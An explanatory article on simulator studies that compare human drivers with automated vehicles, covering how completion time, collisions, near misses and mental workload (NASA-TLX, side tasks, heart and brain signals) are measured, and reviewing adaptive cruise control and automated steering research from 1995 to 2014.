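# Human drivers and automated vehicles compared in simulators: completion time, collisions and mental workload

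## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A driving simulator is a set of controls and screens for driving a virtual car. Since the 1990s, researchers have used simulators to compare human driving with automated driving, in which a computer steers the car and controls its speed. Most of these experiments measure how long a drive takes, how often the car collides with something, or how much mental effort the drive requires from the person in the simulator. Simulators let researchers study crashes without injuring anyone and present the same hazard to every driver.

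"Human versus autonomous" can refer to three different experiments, and a result from one does not carry over to the others. One event that shows the differences is a slower car cutting in from the next lane on a motorway, leaving a gap of 30 metres.

### Three comparisons

A researcher may compare the same person driving manually and supervising an automated car. On the manual drive, the participant steers and controls the speed throughout. On the automated drive, the car does both while the participant watches the road and steps in if necessary. Another vehicle cuts in on both drives, and the researcher records how close the two vehicles come, whether they collide and how demanding the participant found each drive. Because a human is responsible both times, the results apply to people working with automation and don't show how well the automation would cope alone.

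Other experiments study the take-over, the driver's return to manual control after a period of automated driving. The car drives while the participant reads or watches a film. It then gives a take-over request, the signal to resume control, and a few seconds later the other vehicle cuts in. The interval between the request and the hazard is the time budget. A separate group of participants meets the same cut-in after driving by hand throughout. By then everyone should be driving and the automation never has to handle the cut-in, so a difference in collisions between the groups measures the effect of having been away from the task.

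A study can also compare a human driver with software that drives with nobody at the wheel. Participants handle the cut-in manually, and then a program drives the same virtual car from the same position at the same speed. Workload can't be compared in this design, because a program has none. Some researchers also replace the participants with a human benchmark, which is a measured or modelled driver against which they judge the automated system.

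The three experiments can produce opposite results for the same car without contradicting each other. For example, a program might brake for the cut-in sooner than any participant, but a participant who has just put down a book might swerve too late when that program hands back control.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual vocabulary for driving automation. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). The comparisons above use only the middle levels.

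At Level 2, supervised automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and respond to whatever the system misses. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may do something else but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, driverless operation, the car also handles its own failures, stopping safely if necessary, and anyone inside is a passenger. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a plain-language chart, places the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Someone in the driver's seat is still driving when using a Level 2 feature, even with both feet off the pedals, but not when using a Level 3 feature.

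The levels describe the role that a system's design gives to the person, regardless of what the person actually does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road while the car keeps its distance automatically still has the role of driver. In a simulator, the level therefore depends largely on the instructions. The same program is Level 2 if the experimenter tells participants to watch the road, and Level 3 if the experimenter promises them a warning and gives them a magazine to read.

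SAE International first issued its levels in January 2014, and older studies use other labels, especially "highly automated driving". *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) applies that label to any system that controls both steering and speed, so its pooled figures can mix people who had to watch the road with people who could ignore it. SAE International avoids "autonomous" and "self-driving" because people use both words inconsistently. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap between the clarity the SAE levels provide and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand by them, but adds that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

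### From desktop screens to moving cabs

The simplest simulators stand on a desk. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) seated 32 drivers half a metre from three screens, with a video-game steering wheel and pedals. More elaborate simulators put the driver in a real car cab facing large screens. The most elaborate, such as the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa, place a full vehicle body on a moving platform and surround it with images. The platform shifts and tilts so that the driver feels some of the braking and cornering. Researchers disagree about how much of this an experiment needs. Motion probably matters little when drivers only have to notice a warning, but much more when they have to judge how hard to brake.

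Even the best simulator distorts behaviour. Participants know that a crash will hurt nobody, so they may take more risks or pay less attention than on a real road. Some participants also fall ill. *A Systematic Review of In-Vehicle Physiological Indices and Sensor Technology* (Kanakapura Sriranga, Lu and Birrell, 2023) covered 32 studies of drivers' heart and breathing signals, 21 of them in simulators, and found several in which participants reported discomfort or dropped out because of motion sickness.

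The automated side of the comparison needs as much scrutiny as the human side, because the "automation" in a simulator is often a script. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the car followed a path that an experienced driver had recorded. Such a car has no camera or radar, so sun glare and sensor faults affect it only if the experimenter scripts them. This is a reasonable way to study how people behave around automation, but it gives no evidence about how well automated cars drive.

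In computer-only simulation, a different method with a similar name, programs control every vehicle, including any that represents a human driver. A researcher can run the cut-in thousands of times with slightly different gaps and speeds. The human driver is a set of equations for reacting and braking, so any error in those equations affects the result.

### Time

Task completion time is how long a driver or program takes to finish a set drive, lap or manoeuvre. For a whole drive it equals the distance divided by the average speed, so 20 kilometres take 12 minutes at 100 km/h and just under 11 minutes at 110 km/h. The experimenter usually chooses the automated car's speed. If the program holds the speed limit exactly while participants drift above or below it, the difference in time comes from the experimenter's setting and the participants' habits. Instructions also affect the result, because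 participants who have agreed to drive normally are not trying to arrive first. Time is a better test of ability on a race track, where participants are trying to drive the shortest possible lap and the program is designed to do the same.

Researchers also time single manoeuvres, such as a lane change around a stopped car. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 take-over studies in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and found three that did so. These studies measured the time from the take-over request to the end of the lane change, for instance when the centre of the car crossed the lane line. This time includes both the driver's reaction and the movement itself, and a short time may simply mean that the driver swerved violently.

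Take-over time is the time from the take-over request, or from the hazard's appearance, to the driver's first control action. The choice of starting point matters most in comparisons with drivers who never gave up control, because they receive no request and can be timed only from the hazard. If the car issues its request five seconds before another vehicle cuts in, and the driver brakes one second after the cut-in, the take-over time is six seconds from the request but one second from the hazard.

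The end point varies even more. Timing commonly stops when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2° or pressed the brake pedal through 10% of its travel. Cao and colleagues found steering thresholds from 0.25° to 10°, and one study with a brake threshold of 0.036%. With a very low threshold, a hand settling on the wheel can register as steering, while a high threshold adds the time it takes to turn that far. Thirty of the 71 studies instead recorded when the driver switched the automation off. Some authors measured "reaction time" to the start of the manoeuvre, others to the moment when the driver's hands reached the wheel.

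A short take-over time does not guarantee a safe take-over. Zhou and colleagues compared returning control to the driver all at once with sharing it, where the car gave equal weight to the driver's inputs and the automation's. In their urgent condition, the car ahead braked hard at the moment of the take-over request. One driver reacted 0.8 seconds sooner under shared control but still came closer to a collision because the braking was ineffective.

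### Collisions and near misses

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by exposure, and exposure can mean two things. In most simulator studies it is the number of staged conflicts, hazards that the experimenter places in the drive. If 40 drivers each meet one cut-in and four of them crash, the rate is 10%. In traffic records exposure is distance, and four crashes in two million miles make two per million miles. For any one kind of conflict, a simple formula connects the two rates:

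collisions per mile = conflicts per mile × collisions per conflict

A staged experiment estimates only the last term, and only for the conflict that the experimenter chose. Changing the gap by a few metres can make a cut-in easy or impossible to avoid, so the percentage means little without the details of the scene. Automation may also change how many conflicts arise, for example by keeping a longer distance from the car ahead, but an experiment that stages the same number for everybody cannot measure this effect. Crash rates per mile include it, but comparing them fairly requires complete crash reports and similar roads, since motorways and city streets have different dangers.

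Zero collisions in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If the true collision rate in a staged conflict were 9.5%, a group of 30 drivers would still have no collisions one time in twenty.

Partly for this reason, many experimenters measure near misses. Of the 71 studies that Cao and colleagues reviewed, seven counted collisions and 17 reported the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. In the cut-in example, a gap of 30 metres that closes at 10 metres per second gives 3 seconds. The minimum is the smallest value during the event, usually between the take-over request and the end of the evasive manoeuvre. A larger minimum indicates a safer outcome.

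The formula assumes that both vehicles hold their speed. If the car that has cut in then brakes at 9.8 metres per second squared, the rate Zhou and colleagues used for their lead car, a follower who does nothing hits it after about 1.7 seconds, not 3. The measure can also fail to reflect danger. Two cars travelling five metres apart at the same speed have no finite time to collision because their closing speed is zero, yet the driver behind would have almost no chance of avoiding a crash if the car in front braked.

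A study that reports only the mean of a near-miss measure does not show whether anyone crashed. In the same experiment, the mean minimum time to collision was better with shared control than with an immediate return to manual driving, in both ordinary and urgent conditions, yet several drivers crashed under shared control in the urgent condition. Zhou and colleagues also calculated how long the time to collision stayed below a danger threshold, and found no significant difference on that measure.

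### Mental workload: ratings

Mental workload is the mental effort that a task requires of a person. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from ratings, performance on side tasks or bodily signals. They do not fully agree on what it is. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite an earlier count of 68 definitions and describe a dispute about whether workload is a real state or only a name for the score on a particular test. If it is a real state, different measures of it should rise and fall together, but in several studies, including some that used ratings and side tasks in cars, they have not.

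Lower workload is not always better, because too little demand can leave a driver less attentive or less ready to act. This state is called underload, and a person supervising an automated vehicle on an empty motorway could easily experience it.

The most common rating method is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. People use its six scales to rate mental demand (thinking, deciding and looking), physical demand (pushing, pulling and turning), temporal demand (time pressure), their own performance, the effort it took and their frustration. Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

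In the original procedure, which NASA describes in its manual, people also weight the scales. They see all 15 possible pairs and choose, from each pair, the factor that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Here is one driver's questionnaire:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
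|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 45 | 4 | 180 |
| Frustration | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Total | 210 | 15 | 635 |

The weighted score is 635 ÷ 15, or 42.3. The plain average, known as the raw TLX, is 210 ÷ 6, or 35. The two scores differ by more than seven points for the same driver on the same drive.

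*Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that most researchers now use the raw version because weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) accepts the raw average only where the six factors are known to matter about equally, but it also finds serious faults in the weights. A person who chooses consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the table, however much or little the factors differ in importance. The top factor can never count for more than a third of the score, and the bottom one counts for nothing.

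That last fault matters for automated driving, which reduces the work done by the hands and feet. If automation cut this driver's physical demand from 20 to 5 and changed nothing else, the raw score would fall by 2.5 points but the weighted score would stay the same. Scores from different studies can be compared reliably only if the studies used the same scoring method.

The performance scale runs from good on the left to poor on the right, so a low number is favourable, and NASA warns that this order has confused some people. If the driver in the table marked 70 by mistake instead of 30, the raw score would rise from 35 to almost 42. In an automated drive, it is also unclear whether the person is rating their own performance or the car's.

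People normally fill in the questionnaire after the drive. NASA found that ratings lost little when people gave them later with a video replay, but most driving studies offer no replay. Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues list bias after long tasks among the weaknesses of ratings. A single score for 20 quiet minutes and one alarming take-over can hide both. For a similar reason, de Winter and colleagues excluded studies from their pooled ratings if participants used the automation for less than 75% of the driving time. They included ratings from another questionnaire, the Rating Scale Mental Effort, which uses a single line from 0 to 150, and divided its scores by 1.5 to convert them to a range of 0 to 100.

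### Mental workload: side tasks and bodily signals

A side task measures workload by how much mental capacity the driver has to spare. The participant drives while doing a second task, such as finding symbols on a screen or repeating numbers from memory. Researchers take a better score on the side task as a sign that the driving imposed a lower workload.

The choice of task can determine the result in advance. Someone steering by hand has to look at the road and make corrections every three seconds or so, and can only glance at a dashboard screen. With steering and speed both automated, the driver can look at the screen for much longer, so De Winter and colleagues expected drivers to do better on screen tasks with automation. If a driver completes 20 such tasks a minute with automation and 10 without, the difference is stronger evidence that the driver's eyes were free than that the mental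 workload was lower. Spoken tasks avoid this problem. In the n-back task, for example, the driver hears a series of numbers and repeats the latest one, the one before it, or the one before that.

The detection-response task is a more standardised side task. Every three to five seconds the driver receives a signal and presses a button worn on one finger as soon as they notice it. Slower or missed responses indicate higher workload. Under ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), the international standard, a response is valid if it begins between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. The hit rate is the number of valid responses divided by the number of signals, excluding signals the driver answered too early. The signal may be a light on the dashboard, a light on a headset or a small vibrator on the shoulder. The headset light and the vibrator avoid a problem with the dashboard light, which a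 driver checking a mirror can miss without being under mental strain.

ISO wrote the standard for testing phones, radios and navigation systems while the driving task stays the same. The standard does not cover the demands of steering and braking, but ISO allows researchers to adapt the method to them, and a comparison of manual with automated driving depends on that adaptation. ISO also cautions that a task with very frequent hand movements, about one a second or more, can slow the button presses regardless of mental load, so manual drivers might be slower than supervisors partly because their hands are busy. ISO does not claim that the measure is directly linked to crash risk. For example, watching a pedestrian for several seconds takes little thought but is dangerous for a driver.

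The detection-response task also disturbs what it measures. *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants tried to hold a constant speed on a simulated motorway. Their acceleration varied more when they also had to respond to signals, and the signals affected how long they took to do another task. It is therefore better to measure completion times on a drive without the signals.

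Bodily signals can be recorded throughout the drive without questioning the driver. Heart rate is the number of beats per minute, and heart-rate variability is the variation in the intervals between beats. Both change with workload, but a short reading of variability normally takes two to five minutes of data, according to Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues, which is far longer than most take-overs last. The heart also responds to things other than mental effort. *Multimodal characterization of male drivers' affect-relevant and workload-related responses* lists traffic, alertness and tension, and mentions the sharp rise in heart rate that often occurs as drivers enter a tunnel. An automated car that frightens its passenger could therefore raise heart rate as much as a difficult manual drive.

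Brain measurements assess mental workload more directly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy uses light to track blood flow near the brain's surface. Aminosharieh Najafi, Affanni and colleagues (2023), in *Driver Attention Assessment Using Physiological Measures from EEG, ECG, and EDA Signals*, recorded EEG, heart and skin signals while people met obstacles on a simulated highway in manual and automated driving. Movement contaminates such recordings, and people move more when they steer, so part of any difference between manual and automated driving may be muscle noise.

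One way to check all these measures is to raise the workload deliberately and see whether they change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Drivers' Mental Workload by Multimodal Measures*, gave simulator drivers no side task, an easier n-back task or a harder one. As difficulty increased, workload ratings rose and performance on the n-back task fell. This shows that ratings respond to an added memory task, but not whether they respond equally well when automation takes over part of the driving.

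### Study designs

Each participant drives under every condition in a within-person design, but under only one in a between-group design. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation that comes from some people rating everything as harder than others do. Suppose workload ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the same person's manual and automated ratings correlate at 0.6. With 32 people, a within-person study estimates the difference between conditions with a standard error of about 3 points. Splitting them into two groups of 16 gives a standard error of about 7 points, which is large enough to hide a moderate effect.

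The drawback of testing the same people in both conditions is that one drive affects the next. Participants learn the simulator, get tired or begin to guess what the experimenter has planned. Counterbalancing partly addresses this by having half the participants drive manually first and the other half start with automation. Zhou and colleagues counterbalanced the order across two groups of 16 and collected a NASA-TLX questionnaire after each of five drives of about four minutes.

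Counterbalancing the order of the drives spreads practice and fatigue evenly across the conditions, but a driver who has met one sudden cut-in will still watch for another. Separate groups, with one unexpected hazard per person, are therefore better for studying collisions, even though they need many more participants. Repetition affects ratings of ordinary driving less.

### Relative and absolute validity

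A simulator has relative validity if it shows the same direction of difference between conditions as the road does, and absolute validity if it gives the same values. For example, drivers might rate the mental workload of manual driving at 45 and of supervising automation at 30 in a simulator, but at 55 and 40 in a real car. The simulator would have relative validity because manual driving is rated higher in both settings, but not absolute validity because the ratings differ.

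In *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, Young, Hsieh and Seaman gave people an easy and a harder memory task, in a laboratory and on a real road, and timed their responses to a vibration. The harder task slowed responses in both places, by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory and 135 on the road. It is unclear whether the effect was larger on the road, because with margins of 21 and 34 milliseconds the two ranges overlap, and the groups had only 16 and 15 people. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found a similar pattern when it compared a driving simulator with a set-up that involved no driving. Responses were faster without the driving, but radio tuning slowed people most in both set-ups.

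Relative validity is enough to support a claim that one condition is more demanding than another. Forecasting a system's crashes per million miles requires absolute validity and data on how many conflicts occur in real traffic. A simulator can also be valid for one measure but not for another. A desktop simulator may rank two conditions correctly for workload but incorrectly for braking, because braking relies on a physical sense of speed that the simulator does not provide.

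## 1995 to 2014: the first experiments find that automation lowers workload

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) reached consumer cars in 1995. It holds the driver's chosen speed and slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver still steers. Early versions could brake only moderately. *Effects of intelligent cruise control on driving behaviour*, a Dutch simulator report, notes that drivers had to take over whenever they needed to brake hard. Engineers were also working on automatic steering, and a car with both systems would in effect drive itself along a motorway.

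Researchers disagreed about how this would affect mental workload. Automating a task should leave the driver with less to do, but the driver then has to monitor the automation. Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), and Young and Stanton applied her analysis to cars in *Automotive automation* (1997). Designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, but the designers' own errors cause many of the failures. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, typically watching the system, diagnosing faults and taking over in an emergency. Taking over requires skill, which people lose when automation gives them no chance to practise.

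In *Automatic Intelligent Cruise Control*, Stanton and Young (2006) expected that drivers using adaptive cruise control (ACC) would feel less in control, trust the vehicle less and be less aware of their surroundings. They also thought drivers might have a lower workload and less stress.

### Cruise control that misses the car ahead

Lena Nilsson ran one of the earliest tests, in a Swedish moving-base simulator, and published it in 1995 as *Safety effects of Adaptive Cruise Controls in critical traffic situations*. Ten people drove with ACC and ten drove manually. In one scene, they approached a stationary queue that the ACC could not detect, so it gave no warning. Four ACC drivers and one manual driver crashed into the queue. The result is weak because the groups were so small. If ACC made no difference, five crashes among 20 drivers would still split at least this unevenly between the groups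 about 30% of the time.

Nobody crashed in the other two scenes, and the ACC drivers braked slightly sooner in both. When a car suddenly pulled out, they took 1.11 seconds to brake, compared with 1.17 for manual drivers. When the car ahead braked hard and the ACC sounded a warning that it had reached its limit, they took 1.33 seconds, compared with 1.49 for manual drivers. Workload ratings were similar, at 31 out of 100 for the ACC group and 34 for the manual group. Nilsson blamed the crashes on what drivers expected the system to do, not on increased workload or reduced alertness.

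Inexperience with ACC may partly explain such expectations, since most early participants had never used it. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) compared people who used ACC in their own cars with people who did not, in a similar scene with a stopped vehicle ahead. Both groups had a higher risk of collision when driving with ACC.

In a 1997 experiment at the University of Southampton, Neville Stanton, Mark Young and Barry McCaulder tested how drivers responded when ACC failed. Twelve people with an average age of 21 followed another car along a straight road, first manually and then with ACC. At a set point, the ACC failed without warning. Young and Stanton describe the fault as a failure to detect that the lead car was braking, while de Winter and colleagues describe it as unintended acceleration. In both accounts, four of the 12 drivers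 hit the car in front.

A third of 12 people is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. It also has to be compared with the rate for manual driving, because some people would hit a hard-braking car without any automation. In 2001, Stanton and colleagues found that 17 of 20 drivers with a failing ACC ran into a hard-braking lead car, compared with 4 of 20 driving manually, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

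The type of failure also affects how dangerous it is. In 2013 Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (Josef Nilsson, not Lena) gave 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator two adaptive cruise control failures each. Partial braking ended in a collision 43% of the time and was the most dangerous fault, worse than no braking, perhaps because a car that slows a little can seem to be braking enough.

### Adding automatic steering

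The 1997 failure experiment also measured workload by having drivers compare pairs of figures on a display whenever they had time. They completed 41% more comparisons with ACC than without it. Everybody drove manually first, so some of that gain may have come from practice.

Young and Stanton's *Automotive automation* describes a better-controlled experiment that also included automatic steering. The simulator was the front half of a Ford Orion facing a single colour monitor. The display ran at 25 frames a second, and a vehicle 200 metres away was one pixel wide. After 30 minutes of practice, 30 people drove for ten minutes in each of four conditions, in random order. They followed a car travelling at a steady 70 mph and compared pairs of rotated matchstick figures when they could spare the attention. After each drive, they filled in a NASA-TLX questionnaire.

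| Condition | NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | Correct figure comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 63.3 | 106 |
| ACC | 61.4 | 114 |
| Automatic steering | 35.4 | 179 |
| ACC and automatic steering | 19.6 | 215 |

Automatic steering made a large difference on both measures, but ACC alone made no significant difference on either. This was partly because the lead car never changed speed, which made it easy to follow and left little work for ACC to take over. Young and Stanton returned to this in 2004 in *Taking the load off*, which reports that workload in their experiments depended on how much the lead car's speed varied, not on its average speed. Bends may also have cancelled any relief that ACC gave on the straights, because some of the 1997 participants said it forced them through corners faster than they would have driven.

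The lead car also set the pace. Mean speed stayed between 70.0 and 70.5 mph in all four conditions, so drivers covered almost the same distance in the same time with or without automation. This made the workload comparison fairer, but it meant that automation could not make the journey faster or slower.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

By 2014, De Winter and colleagues could pool 37 studies with 1,049 participants in total. They paired each of five search terms for automation with each of five for human factors, and the 25 Google Scholar searches returned 4,271 titles. Twenty-one studies met their criteria, and other searches added 16. Thirty-two of the 37 studies measured workload by questionnaire, and 12 counted the tasks that drivers completed on a display in the car.

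For the questionnaire analysis, the researchers accepted only studies that used the NASA-TLX or the Rating Scale Mental Effort, because home-made scales would have been hard to compare. They dropped papers that gave incomplete data or reported only statistically significant results, which would have exaggerated the effect of automation. Where a paper had a graph but no numbers, they measured the values from the graph.

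A meta-analysis often divides each study's difference by its standard deviation to make results from different scales comparable. De Winter and colleagues used the raw means instead. Raw scores are easier to interpret, and many of the studies had not published the standard deviations needed for the usual method. Without them, the researchers also could not weight studies by their precision. They calculated each average twice, once with all studies weighted equally and once with larger studies weighted more.

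When studies were weighted equally, mean workload was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and 22.7% when the car controlled both steering and speed. Weighting by sample size changed these figures by about a point at most. Workload ratings were lower with ACC than with manual driving in 22 of 24 comparisons, and lower with both steering and speed automated in 15 of 15. Drivers completed 112% as many display tasks with ACC as they did when driving manually, and 261% as many with both functions automated.

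Of the 16 experiments that rated workload with both functions automated, 15 used simulators. The other used a real military truck, in which workload ratings fell from 51 to 40. Few researchers studied the question in ordinary cars on real roads until 2016.

### How much depends on one group

The difference between 43.5% and 22.7% is not a like-for-like comparison. The manual figure averages 31 experiments and the automated figure 16, and only 15 experiments contributed to both. Seven of the 16 automated scores came from Young, working alone or with Stanton, and ranged from 11 to 24 with an average of 16. The other nine averaged 28. Counting only the 15 experiments with both scores gives this picture:

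| Experiments | Number | Manual driving | Steering and speed automated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Stanton | 6 | 61.3 | 15.3 | 46.0 |
| All others | 9 | 37.9 | 27.6 | 10.3 |
| Together | 15 | 47.3 | 22.7 | 24.6 |

The smallest reduction in a Young and Stanton experiment was 35 points, and the largest in any other experiment was 22. One of the six is almost certainly the 1997 experiment described above. The meta-analysis lists it under a 2007 publication, but the ratings, the number of participants and their average age all match.

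It is not obvious why Young and Stanton's results were so different. The matchstick task probably explains some of their high manual scores. However, *Miles away* (Young and Stanton, 2007) found that the side task inflated workload ratings in every condition, so it cannot explain the very low scores with automation. The difference may also be due to the lack of a critical event, such as a car braking hard, on their drives. Seven of the other nine experiments included one, but in the two that did not, ratings fell by only 11 and 9 points.

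Experience made some difference within their data. Automation reduced workload by 55 points in a group with an average age of 20 and by 35 points in one with an average age of 48. Short drives are an unlikely explanation. In an experiment by Saxby and colleagues, workload ratings were the same for ten minutes of automated driving as for ten minutes of manual driving. They differed only on a 50-minute drive, because the manual drivers' workload kept rising.

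All nine experiments other than Young and Stanton also found that automation lowers rated workload. However, the reduction they found was half the 20-point gap between the headline averages, which include Young and Stanton.

The 261% average for display tasks depends even more on the same Southampton laboratory, which supplied seven of the nine results. Here, however, excluding its work would raise the average, because its experiments average about 225% and the two from elsewhere gave 246% and 533%. The 533% came from ten people who completed 6.6 searches when driving manually and 35.2 with automation. Without that result, the overall average falls to about 228%.

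### Beyond ratings and displays

De Winter and colleagues found no significant difference between manual and automated driving in performance on side tasks that didn't require looking. In one experiment, drivers judged sentences and recalled words over a hands-free telephone. They made 67.0 correct judgements with ACC and 67.3 without. In another, 49 people played Twenty Questions and did about equally well whether they or the car drove. This was the only experiment with a non-visual task that compared manual driving with a car that controlled both steering and speed. De Winter and colleagues suspect that the effects are small and that the experiments had too few participants to detect them. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the large gains appear only on tasks where vision limited the driver's performance.

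Heart rate points weakly towards lower workload, and De Winter and colleagues call this evidence "rather frail". In the largest comparison, heart rate averaged 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving, 78.0 with ACC and 75.6 with both functions automated. But everyone drove manually first and with both functions automated last, and the heart slows as people settle into an experiment. In a different simulator study, heart rate fell by about three beats a minute between the first and second halves of the session, whether the person or the automation was driving. Truck drivers in a third study had a slightly faster pulse with automation.

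### Relief or underload?

If automation lowers workload, one view is that this is purely a benefit, because the driver can spend the spare attention on the road or on something more pleasant. In a convoy experiment with a real military vehicle, 12 people had to spot barrels, cones and other targets along the route. They found 47% of the targets when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove.

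This benefit depends on what drivers pay attention to. In a simulator, people doing visual side tasks noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars that appeared beside the road when the car drove itself, compared with 77% when they drove manually. Many drivers don't watch the road when they are free to choose. Jamson, Merat and colleagues, in *Fully-Automated Driving*, were among those who recorded what drivers did instead. On a Japanese test track, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car even though the experimenters had told them that its steering might fail. De Winter and colleagues conclude that drivers can be more or less aware of their surroundings with automation than when driving manually, depending on motivation and instructions.

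Young and Stanton argued that low workload is itself harmful. They said driving is rarely too demanding, so automation mostly relieves people of work they could already manage. Young and Stanton's *Attention and automation* begins its explanation of the harm with Daniel Kahneman's 1973 model, in which attention is a single pool of limited size and performance suffers when demands exceed that limit. Christopher Wickens later proposed separate resources for seeing and hearing, for verbal and spatial information, and for thinking and responding. Researchers had accepted that age, mood or arousal might lower the limit over long periods, but they did not expect it to change with the demands of the task from one drive to the next.

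Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that a driver's attentional capacity shrinks when the task becomes easier, which they called malleable attentional resources theory. Suppose, for illustration, that a manual driver has 100 units of attention and driving takes 60, and that automation cuts the demand to 20. An emergency that needs 70 units is manageable when driving manually, and also with automation if capacity stays at 100. But if capacity has shrunk to 40, supervising the car still feels comfortable, while the emergency needs almost twice the attention the driver has.

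To test the idea, Young and Stanton compared the number of correct answers on the side task with the time drivers spent looking at it. Drivers gave more correct answers in total when the car was automated, but fewer for each second of looking, which Young and Stanton took as evidence of reduced capacity. A more ordinary explanation is that manual drivers had to answer quickly before looking back at the road, while drivers with nothing else to do could take their time.

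The crashes after ACC failures fit the theory, but they also fit several other explanations. Nilsson's explanation was mistaken expectations. Donald Norman had argued in 1990 that the fault lay in automation that gave operators too little feedback. Sleepiness is another possible explanation. In a 2003 experiment, 25 people took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp with automation and 1.06 seconds when driving manually, and many complained of drowsiness after sessions of only about ten minutes.

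One of Young's own experiments fits the theory poorly. In 2000 he had 44 people face two failures each, one with ACC alone and one with both steering and speed automated. Each time, the automation stopped without an obvious warning just as the lead car began to brake. Automating the steering as well lowers workload much further, so under the theory capacity should have shrunk more and fewer people should have responded. But 27 of the 44 responded with ACC alone and 25 with both automated. Experience of a failure had a much larger effect, with only 16 responding the first time and 36 the second. Supervising was no more demanding the second time, but the drivers now knew that the system could fail.

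Before they had fully worked out the theory, Young and Stanton suggested in *Automotive automation* how to test it. If capacity shrinks, drivers should perform worse after a failure without feeling dissatisfied beforehand. If capacity stays the same and drivers only sense a mismatch between what the task requires and what they can give, they should be dissatisfied but perform about as well as before.

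### Automation that fails every few minutes

In most of these experiments, the automation worked perfectly or failed once. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on simulated city roads in which drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes. The 2014 meta-analysis had already included ratings from both. In one, 24 people sat at a desktop simulator for four drives of about 12 minutes. In the other, 27 people sat in a Jaguar saloon in front of projectors for four drives of about six minutes. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the automation could fail or switch off.

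With steering and speed both automated throughout, the average NASA-TLX score fell from 32 to 31 in the desktop experiment and from 43 to 31 in the Jaguar. But drivers in the Jaguar changed gear by hand on the manual drive and had an automatic gearbox on the others, so some of the work they were spared was unrelated to self-driving. In the desktop experiment, every drive used an automatic gearbox.

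The desktop averages were nearly identical, but the separate scales moved in opposite directions. Physical demand and effort fell in both experiments, and mental demand and time pressure also fell in the Jaguar. In the desktop experiment, however, frustration was significantly higher in both conditions that automated speed than in manual driving. In the Jaguar, drivers found full automation more frustrating than automatic steering alone, and 11 of the 27 named automatic steering as the easiest or their favourite condition. Twelve said that ACC made them stressed or uneasy, often because they could not tell whether the car would stop in time.

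Besides the frequent failures, the drivers may also have been frustrated because they could not override the automation. In an earlier experiment with a system that enforced the speed limit, frustration was 60 out of 100, compared with 15 in manual driving, probably because drivers could no longer overtake.

Despite the irritation, people dealt well with hazards they could see. All but one of the desktop drivers avoided a pedestrian or dog that walked into the road, and the one who did not was steering and controlling the speed at the time. In the Jaguar, drivers braked about a second after a stop sign flashed up, with or without automation. These results are closer to what Young and Stanton expected if capacity does not shrink, which was more dissatisfaction and little loss of performance. However, drivers who expect trouble every three minutes have little chance to become underloaded, so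 the results are not decisive.

A braking lead car caused five collisions in the Jaguar, all with ACC. ACC drivers reacted faster on average than manual drivers, in 1.29 seconds against 1.53, but ACC left them less room to brake. It kept the car 23 metres behind the one in front, while manual drivers chose an average of 40 metres. At 50 km/h, a driver with the average ACC gap and reaction time had to brake at about 5 metres per second squared to avoid a collision, compared with about 3 for the average manual driver. With both functions automated, the gap was 21 metres, but drivers reacted in 1.01 seconds and nobody crashed.

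Drivers missed failures that came without a warning sound. At two junctions on each desktop drive, the automated car slowed to 11 km/h for a red light, then switched its automation off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. The only clue was a slight change in the sound of the car, which rolled through the light unless the driver braked. Eight of the 24 drivers ran a red light this way when the car was automated throughout, and ten did when it was automated only around junctions. Four ran a red light in manual driving, even though there were more lights they could have run.

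## 2011: a motorway journey takes longer with automation

Young and Stanton's participants had to follow a lead car travelling at a steady speed. Jamson and colleagues, at the University of Leeds, let participants overtake and switch the automation on and off when they liked. The researchers wanted to test whether automation would make traffic flow more efficiently, and found that drivers took about 7% longer to cover the same distance when they had automation.

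### The Leeds experiment

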